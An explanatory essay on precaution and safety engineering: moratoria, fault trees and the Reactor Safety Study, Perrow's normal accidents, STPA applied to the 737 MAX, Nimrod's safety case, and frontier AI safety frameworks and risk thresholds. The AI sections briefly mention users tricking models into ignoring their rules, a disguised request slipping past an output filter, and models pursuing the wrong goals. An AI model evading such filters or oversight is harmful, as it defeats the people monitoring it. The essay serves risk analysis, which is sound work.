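In *Emerging Technologies, Extreme Uncertainty, and the Principle of Rational Precautionary Reasoning*, Beyleveld and Brownsword ask when a ban or moratorium is rational if regulators know only that an activity might cause some harm, with a probability anywhere between 0 and 1. They argue that the harm must be worse than losing the activity's benefits unnecessarily. The 1974 moratorium passes this test easily, since a seven-month delay is a small loss compared with an epidemic.

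The test is too easy to pass on its own, so it needs Hansson's requirement that a danger be scientifically plausible. Beyleveld and Brownsword cite a distinction between hypothetical risks, which accepted theory supports although nobody has observed them, and speculative risks, which neither theory nor experience supports. The dangers that worried biologists in 1974 were hypothetical, and so are those of mirror life. The risk that self-copying nanorobots will eat the planet is much closer to speculative.

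Even a plausible danger does not always require a pause. Before two large particle colliders opened, a few physicists feared that collisions might start a process that would destroy the Earth. Experts could assess this risk during construction, so nobody had to stop work.

A pause is also worth little unless someone uses the time to learn. In the same way, the company should leave the forest standing only if biologists are going to study it. The 1974 letter proposed a conference to reconsider the question, which gave the scientists a task and a likely end date. In 2014 the American government stopped funding certain experiments that could make influenza and two other viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause three years later, after a risk assessment, and introduced a special review for such proposals. The pause applied only to government money, so it did not cover privately funded work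 or laboratories abroad with other funders.

The people who would do the research know most about it, but they also have careers to protect. In the 1970s, critics of Asilomar complained that scientists were making policy on a matter of public concern. Outsiders could at least help decide how much risk is acceptable and what evidence would be enough to resume the research.

Berg and Singer favour guidelines that change promptly with new knowledge, and the slow European reform supports their view. But an agency that can revise rules quickly can also loosen them quickly under pressure from industry. Requiring it to publish the evidence for each change, and to consider tightening rules as well as relaxing them, would make this harder.

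A moratorium with a fixed end date lapses if nobody decides to renew it, which is reasonable when mistakes would be small enough to correct. An automatic end would be reckless for mirror bacteria, because the passage of time alone does not make them less dangerous. A moratorium on them should continue until specific evidence justifies lifting it, an approach some people also propose for superintelligence. Researchers can gather much of the evidence on mirror bacteria safely, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules that cannot reproduce. If the only remaining way to test the danger were to build the organism, the moratorium would have to become permanent.

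## What safety engineers do about risk

Most new technologies go ahead without a moratorium, and engineers then have to make them safe enough to use. They were doing this long before anyone could calculate the probability of an accident. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) lists 24 principles found in the engineering literature and sorts them into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves, designs that fail safely, and procedures.

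### Three principles of safe design

Inherent safety means removing a hazard instead of guarding against it. A factory that cleans parts with a flammable solvent can install sprinklers and keep sparks away, or it can switch to a solvent that does not burn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main reason to prefer switching is that as long as flammable material is present, an unforeseen chain of events may set it alight.

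The pesticide plant at Bhopal in India relied on three added protections against leaks of methyl isocyanate, a very poisonous liquid: a refrigeration unit, a gas scrubber and a flare tower. One night in December 1984, about 40 tonnes escaped and killed thousands of people. The refrigeration unit was off, the flare tower was out of service and the scrubber could not handle that much gas. The plant used the chemical only as an intermediate and could have stored much less of it.

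Removing one hazard can introduce another. Early refrigerators contained poisonous gases such as sulphur dioxide, and around 1930 chemists found substitutes that were neither poisonous nor flammable. These substitutes later damaged the ozone layer.

A safety factor makes a structure stronger than its expected load requires. Engineers often design bridges to carry two or three times the heaviest load they predict. Similarly, toxicologists set limits for food additives by taking the highest dose with no visible effect on animals and dividing it by a safety factor, traditionally 100. If that dose is 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the limit for people is 0.05 milligrams per kilogram.

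Hansson lists five problems that a structure's extra strength protects against. Loads may be heavier than expected or materials weaker, and engineers can sometimes estimate how likely that is. But the theory of how the structure fails may also be wrong, the structure may fail in a way nobody knows about, or somebody may have made a mistake in the design.

Engineers also put several barriers between a hazard and the people it could harm. Sweden plans to seal its nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them deep in rock. The clay should hold back radioactive material if a canister leaks, and the rock should slow whatever gets through the clay. Hansson says a standard risk calculation would not require all these barriers.

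He and Möller defend such measures because they protect against dangers nobody can assign a probability to, as well as known risks. An analyst cannot estimate the chance that the copper will fail in some undiscovered way, but the clay will help if it does.

This argument sets no limit on precautions, because any calculation may be wrong and there is always a case for one more barrier. Aircraft designers generally use a safety factor of only 1.5, since a much stronger aircraft would be too heavy to carry many passengers. The British ALARP test sets a limit by comparing the cost of a precaution with the risk it removes, but it works best when someone can estimate that risk. Hansson's lifeboats on an "unsinkable" ship are an easy case because they are a small part of the ship's cost.

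Designers also have to decide which harms to try to prevent. Engineers are held responsible if a bridge collapses, but they have not traditionally treated it as their problem when people jump from the bridge to kill themselves or throw things at the boats below. Hansson points out that a designer can often prevent harm that later users could hardly prevent, though no designer can foresee every misuse. A high railing costs little if it is in the original plans, so an engineer's traditional focus on collapse is a weak excuse for leaving it out.

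### Fault trees and event trees

Regulators often want to know how likely it is that all the barriers will fail. In the early 1970s they could not estimate this for nuclear power by counting disasters, because no American commercial reactor had released a significant amount of radioactivity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, estimated the probability from the failure rates of smaller parts. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), directed the work, which took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million.

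Safety engineers use two kinds of diagram in probabilistic risk assessment. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safety system and works backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause it.

Here is a much simplified example with invented numbers. A reactor's main cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and an emergency system should then flood the core with water. The system fails if its water tank is blocked, which has a probability of 0.0075, or if both of its pumps fail, each with a probability of 0.05. The fault tree gives

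0.0075 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.01

(Adding the two slightly overstates the total, because both could happen at once.) In the event tree, the yearly chance that the pipe breaks and the core then melts is

1/1,000 × 0.01 = 1/100,000

If the building around the reactor fails to contain the radioactivity in one out of ten meltdowns, the yearly chance of a large release is 1 in a million. Rasmussen's team traced thousands of such sequences of failures, then calculated the effects of 140,000 combinations of release, weather and number of people nearby.

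### When the backups fail together

Multiplying probabilities in this way assumes that the failures are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three safety valves in the same factory hall, each of which fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

(1/1,000)³ = 1/1,000,000,000

But one fire could destroy all three valves, and so could a mechanic who makes the same mistake on each. Suppose that 5% of a valve's failures have a cause that strikes all of them. The chance of losing all three is then about

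0.05 × 1/1,000 = 1/20,000

The shared causes make it 50,000 times more likely that all the valves fail together, and the other 95% of failures add almost nothing to that risk. A fourth identical valve would hardly help, because the same causes would probably disable it too. Adding a different kind of device would reduce the risk to 1 in 2 million, even if it failed once in 100 demands, as long as nothing could disable both it and the valves. Engineers can sometimes use maintenance records to estimate the 5% of failures that have shared causes, but a new technology has no such records.

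In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to some insulation while using a candle to look for air leaks. The cables of many safety systems ran close together, so the fire disabled several of them at once. The operators kept the core cool by improvising with other pumps.

### What the Reactor Safety Study got wrong

The study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. For 100 reactors that is 1 in 200 a year, and over forty years the chance of at least one melt would be

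1 − (199/200)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18%

Rasmussen's team expected most core meltdowns to kill nobody. They estimated a 1 in a million chance each year that any of the 100 reactors would have an accident causing 1,000 or more early deaths, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many people in an American city.

These comparisons left out later deaths from cancer because the team lacked similar figures for fires and plane crashes. For an accident with a chance of 1 in a million per reactor-year, the team's figures imply fewer than ten early deaths, but the team also expected about 170 extra cancers a year, most of them over a few decades. If that rate lasted thirty years, there would be about 5,100 cases.

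The study left it to a broader part of society to judge whether the risk was acceptable. But its summary gave readers the impression that nuclear power was far safer than almost anything else. After complaints from Congress, the commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, thought the method of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study was sound but could not tell whether its estimate of accident probability was too high or too low. They were sure that the stated uncertainty, a factor of five in either direction, was too small. The study team had examined only two reactors in detail, extended the results to 98 others, and based some failure rates on very little data.

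The reviewers also objected to the treatment of shared causes. In some cases Rasmussen's team had taken the geometric mean of two extremes, complete independence and complete dependence. For the three valves this would give

√(1/1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000) = 1/1,000,000

which is fifty times lower than the figure based on 5% shared failures. Lewis and colleagues called the procedure arbitrary. They added that nobody can list every sequence of events that leads to an accident, so any such calculation remains open to revision.

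Erdmann, Leverenz and Lellouche (1981) later tried to correct the ranges in *WASH-1400*, proposing a factor of 20 in either direction for the probabilities of accidents with early deaths. The study had put the chance of 100 or more such deaths at 1 in 10 million per reactor-year, so the range would run from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 200 million.

In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) withdrew its support for the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable, but it still wanted its staff to use the method more widely. Ten weeks later a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

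According to the study, the chance of a core melt within the first 500 reactor-years was about 2.5%, and American reactors had run for roughly that long. The study had also identified small leaks and human error as important causes of accidents. Lewis and colleagues had complained six months earlier that the commission was paying too little attention to both. The study's detailed analysis was therefore more reliable on what could go wrong than its overall estimate was on how often accidents would happen.

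The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl involved a Soviet reactor design that the Reactor Safety Study did not cover. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami flooded the backup generators of several reactors, and three cores melted. Lewis and colleagues had doubted the study's conclusion that earthquakes and fires added almost nothing to the risk.

By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. Counting only these three accidents, five cores had melted, or one for every 2,900 reactor-years, a rate about seven times the study's estimate. The United States has had one melt in about 5,000 reactor-years. If the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year were correct, the chance of at least one melt in that time would be about 22%, so the American record does not refute it. But the higher worldwide rate is a reason not to apply the estimate to reactors with other designs,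 sites and operators.

Hansson concludes that fault trees are good at finding weaknesses but cannot establish the total risk. Regulators seldom rely on probabilities alone. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and finds that all five combine probabilities with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. American rules for airliners, for example, forbid designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure.

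### Are some accidents inevitable?

The American sociologist Charles Perrow studied Three Mile Island and concluded that better parts and better operators would not prevent all such accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he classified technologies by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that the operators cannot see or predict. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another so fast that nobody has time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely ruins the others. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thought that small failures in them would eventually combine into a disaster.

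If Perrow was right, extra barriers can make things worse, because each adds parts that can interact. Organizations running systems that are both complex and tightly coupled also face a dilemma, because complexity requires operators who can use their own judgement, while tight coupling requires everybody to follow central instructions immediately. Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but keep and improve aviation and chemical plants.

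Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organizations that seemed to avoid such disasters, which they called high-reliability organizations. They observed air traffic controllers, a nuclear plant and the crews of American aircraft carriers. These organizations trained constantly, had people check each other's work and rewarded those who reported mistakes. On one carrier, a seaman admitted losing a tool on the flight deck. The officers sent the aircraft to land elsewhere while the crew searched for the tool, and the next day they praised him in public.

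The carrier crews also had an answer to Perrow's dilemma. Officers normally gave orders through the ranks. In an emergency, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal, which had never had an accidental detonation and so seemed to support high reliability theory. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he reported many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing a fence and raised the alarm. The figure was a bear, but the alarm set off the wrong signal at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to aircraft carrying nuclear weapons before an officer stopped them. Sagan thought that Perrow's theory explained such events better, and that the military often hid its mistakes instead of learning from them.

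Both theories are hard to test. Perrow gave no measure of complexity or coupling, so a critic cannot easily tell in advance which systems his theory predicts will fail. The Berkeley group chose to study organizations that already had good records, and few companies have a navy's budget or its freedom from competitors.

Aviation is the best evidence that organizations can learn. The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and a colleague estimated that a passenger's chance of dying on a flight was about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. This is consistent with Perrow's view, because he said that accidents would happen, not that they would be frequent. A very low accident rate may be acceptable for airliners, where one accident kills hundreds of people at most. His pessimism matters more in practice for nuclear weapons, where even one accident could be intolerable.

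### Accidents as failures of control

Two crashes of a new airliner, the Boeing 737 MAX, killed 346 people. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019. The plane's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and further forward, which made its nose more likely to rise too far in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. On both flights a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed it down.

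Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that many modern accidents happen without the component failures that engineers use fault trees to trace. Each part may work as intended while the system as a whole becomes dangerous. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, sensors did fail, but MCAS, the software that pushed the planes' noses down, followed its design exactly. Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control and asks how people and machines keep a system within safe limits.

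Her method is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use it on real projects, and *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides it into four steps. Applied to MCAS, the steps would go roughly as follows.

1. **Define the purpose.** The analysts list the losses to prevent, here the deaths of people on board and on the ground. They then list the hazards. In STPA, according to INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. (This is narrower than the usual meaning.) One such state is an aircraft pointing at the ground that its pilots cannot level.
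2. **Draw the control structure.** MCAS and the pilots can both move the stabilizer. MCAS gets its information from one sensor, and the pilots get theirs from instruments, warnings and the feel of the controls. Boeing affects what the pilots know by writing the manuals, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees Boeing. A drawing of this would show a gap, because the pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS.
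3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** A command can be unsafe in four ways, shown in the table.
4. **Identify loss scenarios.** The analysts work out why each unsafe command might occur, and why nobody would correct it.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example from the 737 MAX |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives a command that the system needs | MCAS leaves the nose up when the aircraft is about to stall |
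| A command causes danger | MCAS pushes the nose down in normal flight |
| A command comes too early or too late | The pilots switch off the stabilizer's motor only when the aircraft is flying too fast to move it by hand |
| A command lasts too long or stops too soon | MCAS keeps pushing after the pilots have pulled the nose back up |

For the second row, the fourth step would lead quickly to the single sensor, and also to the question of why the pilots might not save the aircraft. Boeing assumed that they would recognize the problem and respond within about four seconds. In the actual emergencies, they faced several alarms at once, and a warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft. Because Boeing expected pilots to correct any fault, it did not class an MCAS failure as catastrophic, so the rule against single failures did not apply.

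Analysts can turn these scenarios into requirements. MCAS should compare both sensors and not push the nose down repeatedly, and pilots should always be able to overpower it. The FAA required all three changes, along with new training, before the aircraft could carry American passengers again in late 2020.

Finding the right scenario is easy after two crashes, and most studies that favour STPA come from people who developed or use it. An ordinary fault tree could also have shown the danger of relying on one sensor, which a Boeing engineer asked about in a 2015 email. The stronger argument for STPA is that it covers the manuals, the pilots' expectations and the regulator, which engineers looking for broken parts tend to leave out.

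Choosing which losses to list in STPA's first step is an ethical decision. Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, which gave Boeing a reason to say little about MCAS. An analyst may list such a cost as a loss, but someone must then make sure it never gets the same priority as people's lives. STPA also produces no probabilities, so engineers with hundreds of scenarios need another method to decide which to address first and when they have done enough.

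### Safety cases

Many regulators, especially in Britain, require a system's operator to present a safety case, which is an argument that the system is safe. It starts with a claim such as "this oil platform is safe enough to operate", divides it into smaller claims, for instance that a gas leak will not reach the living quarters, and supports each one with calculations, tests or records. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

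The alternative to a safety case is a detailed rulebook. Companies then know what they have to do, but the people who write the rules may not understand a new design, and a company that has followed every rule may stop looking for other dangers. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the operator, who usually knows the most about the system and profits from it, but who also has a strong interest in concluding that it is safe.

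In September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe in a part of the aircraft with no automatic fire extinguisher. The design had carried this risk for more than 30 years. The aircraft nevertheless had a safety case, completed the year before.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), an inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, called the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people who worked on it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

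Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, later described what went wrong with the Nimrod's safety case. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the work to the aircraft's manufacturers. The crews and engineers who used the Nimrod took no part, and very few of them knew a safety case existed. The manufacturers left 40% of the risks open or without proper protection, including the one that destroyed XV230. Officials approved the safety case during a PowerPoint presentation.

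A long record of safe flights is some evidence of safety, but the Nimrod also had fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, which people came to regard as normal. A safety case should have made somebody ask what would happen if leaking fuel met a hot pipe. The people preparing it instead collected documents to support a conclusion they already believed. Leveson makes the same objection to safety cases in general, and thinks analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe.

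Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He wanted to rename them "risk cases", keep them short and have the people who fly and repair the aircraft help write them. He also supports a proposal by John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two engineers at the University of York, to argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe". The Ministry of Defence still uses the name "safety case" in its guidance, though the guidance has a section on what to do if the conclusion of a safety case is that a system is not safe enough.

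XV230 would have had a better chance if independent critics had had the time and authority to reject its safety case. Renaming the safety case would not have saved the aircraft if the same people had made the same assumption. Kelly lists the lack of independent critics among the common faults of safety cases. Regulators can provide this criticism, but only if they examine the argument itself. Haddon-Cave found that auditors had mostly checked whether people had followed the process.

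### Watching what happens after release

Some dangers appear only once a technology is in use. Before carmakers began installing airbags on a large scale around 1990, engineers tested them in many kinds of crash, using dummies that represented adults of different sizes, infants and pregnant women. The airbags still injured many people, mostly slightly. Engineers studied the accidents and changed the design, which made such injuries rarer and less severe.

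By 2008, frontal airbags had killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes in the United States, many of them children or people not wearing seat belts. By then, carmakers had made airbags inflate less forcefully, and officials had told parents to put young children in the back seat. American regulators estimate that frontal airbags had saved about 50,000 lives by 2017, so waiting until engineers had found every fault would have led to far more deaths than the faults caused. That is a good reason to have sold the first airbags when they were still imperfect, but it doesn't justify leaving known faults in later ones.

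Crash-test dummies cannot reproduce how people will behave. Hansson notes that drivers have gone faster or braked later in cars with better brakes, which cancels some of the benefit. Tests also end too soon to reveal slow changes. The Japanese company Takata made airbags with a chemical that could deteriorate after years of heat and humidity and burst the airbag's metal case, spraying fragments at the driver. At least 28 people in the United States died, and carmakers there recalled about 67 million airbags. Takata pleaded guilty to fraud in 2017 for giving carmakers false test data.

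Many countries require companies to monitor medicines and some medical devices after they go on sale. A company that must look for injuries and report them cannot easily claim ignorance, but regulators also need to decide in advance how much evidence will lead to a recall. Otherwise, each new injury can seem too isolated to justify the expense of a recall.

Even a regulator that correctly identifies a danger may act too late. In December 2018, after the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the software. The FAA had already sent pilots a warning, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. Grounding the fleet would have been very expensive for the airlines. The passengers, who bore the risk, did not know about the estimate, and a second 737 MAX crashed three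 months later.

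## Acceptable risk in AI safety frameworks and law

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models decide when to train and release them, and with each decision they accept some risk on other people's behalf. Releasing a model might, for example, slightly raise the chance that a terrorist group succeeds in making a biological weapon.

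At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable unless reduced. By December 2025, 12 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, had published safety frameworks. These policies explain which catastrophic risks the company looks for, which findings will lead to extra safeguards and who makes the decisions. Most cover only two to four risks, typically cyberattacks, biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and loss of human control over an AI system.

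### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

AI safety frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger extra safeguards. One of OpenAI's thresholds covers AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses it if, with its help, the company can make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months.

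A risk threshold directly limits the probability and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares risk thresholds and capability thresholds with compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of computation used to train a model.

| Threshold | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Training takes more than 10²⁵ operations | Easy to measure, even before training | A very rough guide to danger |
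| Capability | The model can give instructions for acquiring a biological weapon | Testers can check it | Leaves out how likely harm is |
| Risk | The chance of criminals using the model to do a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points | Concerns the harm itself | Very hard to estimate |

A model's abilities are only one cause of harm. Suppose two models are equally good at writing malicious software, but people can use one only through a monitored website, while anyone can download the other and remove its safeguards. The second is riskier, although both would cross the same capability threshold. The risk also depends on how many criminals want to use a model and how well their targets can defend themselves.

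Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for stating limits in terms of risk. A company that has just finished an expensive model has a strong motive to decide that its risk is acceptable, and a limit chosen in advance makes this harder. Risk thresholds also express different dangers in the same units. Without them, a company might unknowingly accept ten times as many expected deaths from cyberattacks as from biological weapons. And because a risk threshold does not prescribe particular safeguards, the company can switch to better ones when they appear.

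The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. A company that needs a low estimate to release its model also has a reason to produce one. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues therefore suggested, as a compromise, that companies choose risk thresholds, use them to set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that developers still usually relied on capability thresholds. Some companies linked these thresholds to general descriptions of harm, but seldom to the likelihood of that harm. The European Union has gone a little further by asking developers to define and estimate acceptable risk, but it lets them choose the level. Neither the EU nor California has set a numerical limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

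### From a risk tolerance to a safeguard

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, explain how a company could connect its tests to a stated level of risk. It would need

- a risk tolerance, which is the most risk it may accept;
- a key risk indicator, which is a measurable sign of danger, such as a test score; and
- a key control indicator, which is a measurable sign that the safeguards are strong enough.

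Their example, which is openly fictional, concerns cyberattacks. The tolerance is a 1% chance per year of causing $500 million in economic damage. The risk indicator is a score of 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. A company whose model reaches that score must protect it at level 3 on a five-level security scale, which should keep out criminal gangs. (Leading models have since gone well past 60%, so a real threshold would need harder exercises.)

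Campos and colleagues leave out the arithmetic, but with invented figures it might go as follows. Experts study the exercises that a model scoring 60% can solve. They estimate that a gang that stole such a model would have a 20% chance of doing $500 million of damage within a year. If t is the yearly chance of theft, the company stays within its tolerance when

t × 0.20 ≤ 0.01

t ≤ 0.05

The company's security must therefore keep the chance of theft to at most 5% a year. If a later model would give the gang a 50% chance of success, the limit falls to 2%. Once the company has set its tolerance and measured the model, it can work out how strong the safeguard has to be. If it cannot make the safeguard that strong, Campos and colleagues say it must stop development until it can.

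This calculation covers only theft. Customers could also misuse the model, so the company would need another safeguard, such as a limit on how often people can trick the model into ignoring its rules. The combined risk from theft and misuse would have to stay within the same 1%. Campos and colleagues compare the tolerance to a budget, which a company can divide among the abilities it wants its models to have.

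The 20% is the weakest number here. Touzet and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Malcolm Murray that tried to obtain such figures. Cybersecurity experts looked at increasingly difficult tasks that a model could solve and estimated how likely attackers with that model would be to complete one step of an attack. These estimates link test scores to attackers' chances of success, but they are still expert opinion.

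Campos and colleagues want companies to eventually express their risk tolerance as probability multiplied by severity. A single expected figure does not show how large a disaster could be, so for the largest dangers it would be better to set separate limits for different levels of severity, as the Dutch do for hazardous sites.

### How the frameworks score

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al.) assessed how closely the twelve frameworks followed this approach. It scored each framework on 65 criteria, from 0% if the framework did not mention the subject to 100%. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

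| Company | Overall score | Score for setting a risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Below 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Below 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% |
| Cohere | 8% | Below 10% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | Below 10% |

A company that copied the best practice of its rivals on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Several companies describe outcomes they want to prevent. Meta's list is the most specific and includes widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. OpenAI and xAI set numerical thresholds for severity, but no company combines severity with a probability it would accept. xAI sets no tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind describes its thresholds for models that pursue the wrong goals as exploratory and gives no criteria for acceptable risk from such models. Almost every company scored 0% for seeking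 outside advice or public input on how much risk to accept.

The percentages deserve some caution. Three of the researchers had also helped write the proposal by Campos and colleagues, from which the criteria come. Their organization, SaferAI, had contributed to the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third. The scores also measure written commitments, and a company may do more than it has publicly promised, or less, as when xAI released its Grok 4 model without the report it had promised in its framework. The finding about risk tolerance is more secure, because anyone can check whether a framework states an acceptable probability.

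Companies sometimes weaken their safety frameworks when they revise them. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

### Marginal risk

Many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds beyond the tools people already have. If a web search already produces clear instructions for making a poison, a chatbot that repeats them adds little risk.

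This is a reasonable way to judge a single decision, because withholding a model does little good if criminals can easily get an equally useful one elsewhere. It resembles GAMAB, the French rule that a new transport system must be at least as safe as existing ones. But a new train usually replaces an old one, so a slightly safer train makes the railway safer. A new AI model is often used alongside older ones, and nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

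The result depends on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers compare their models with human performance, with the world at some earlier time, with their own previous models or with those of competitors. If the baseline includes the newest models, it rises with every release. Suppose the yearly chance of a major AI-assisted attack is 1%, and companies may release any model that adds no more than half a percentage point to the current level. After ten releases the chance could be

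1% + 10 × 0.5% = 6%

Every release would pass, although the total risk had become six times as high. The laboratory in Thoma's example could exceed its limit in the same way, by judging each experiment separately. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Total risk might not rise, because defences may also improve, but a company that measures only the risk its own model adds would not know whether it had risen.

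Competition makes the problem worse. In the versions of their frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, both OpenAI and Anthropic could judge their safeguards partly by what competitors were doing. Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if a rival had already developed something equally dangerous without similar protection, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Two companies with such clauses could each use the other as an excuse to weaken their safeguards. The third version of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026, no longer commits the company to pausing unilaterally whenever its safeguards fall short.

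A company could avoid the rising baseline by comparing every model with the tools available at a fixed date, such as 2022. That comparison will get harder as people forget how they worked without AI. A limit on total risk would be better in principle, but no single company can measure or control the total.

### Which engineering methods transfer

Probabilistic assessment works for AI in outline. One formula that Touzet and colleagues discuss multiplies the probability that a model has a dangerous ability, the probability that somebody then misuses it, and the probability that the misuse leads to harm. With invented values of 50%, 10% and 2%, the result is

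0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Attackers, unlike broken pumps, learn from failure. If a hundred fraudulent emails fail, criminals change the next one, so an analyst who treats the attempts as independent will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

Breaking an attack into steps helps a developer decide which of a model's abilities to restrict first, even when the probability estimates are poor. For example, if criminals already write convincing emails but struggle to find flaws in software, a model that finds flaws is a much bigger problem than one that writes better emails.

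STPA, the method that looks for unsafe commands and missing feedback, transfers more easily because it needs no failure rates. Touzet and colleagues apply it to the release of a language model. An automatic filter checks the model's answers against company policy, and a human team monitors the model's use and can overrule the filter. An unsafe command would occur if the filter approved instructions for a dangerous laboratory procedure because the user had disguised the request, and the team reacted too late. An analyst would then ask how quickly the team learns about such requests and who has the authority to block them.

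The method is less helpful for assessing the model itself. Boeing's engineers could read the code of MCAS, the software involved in the 737 MAX crashes, and see what it would do if a sensor failed. AI developers cannot check a model this way. Its behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers how it will act in a new situation.

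Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to use safety cases for some risks, in which a developer can argue that a model is not capable of serious harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model would not attempt it. The first argument is the easiest to support with tests, but it no longer applies once a model has dangerous abilities. The developer then needs evidence that the safeguards work or that the model would not attempt harm, which is much harder to get.

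A long argument also needs great confidence in every part. If a safety case depends on 20 independent claims and the developer is 99% sure of each, the chance that they are all true is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

One false claim in a safety case would not necessarily lead to a disaster, but the case would no longer show that the model was safe. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that safety cases suit AI, which changes quickly, because engineers developed the method for mature systems and it cannot rule out unknown dangers. As with the Nimrod, a long safety case could make people feel safer than they are.

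AI developers lack, above all, the kind of guarantee that other industries use alongside probability estimates. An airliner must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. The US Navy certifies that its submarines are watertight only on verifiable evidence, such as measurements and tests, not on probability estimates. No AI developer can similarly guarantee that a model will refuse every dangerous request. Guarantees are more realistic for the security of the computers that store the model. Amazon, for example, specifies its encryption standards and has used mathematical methods to verify some of its security measures.

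### What the estimates lack

There are few statistics on AI failures. Most incident databases depend on voluntary reports and record them in incompatible ways. The worst outcomes have never happened, so even a complete database could not show how likely they are.

Designs are not stable either. Developers replace their models often, and customers adapt them, connect them to other software or give them more time to work on a problem. Any of these changes can give a model abilities it did not have in testing. Campos and colleagues point out that a model that learned little about dangerous biology in training may still help a user who gives it long technical documents.

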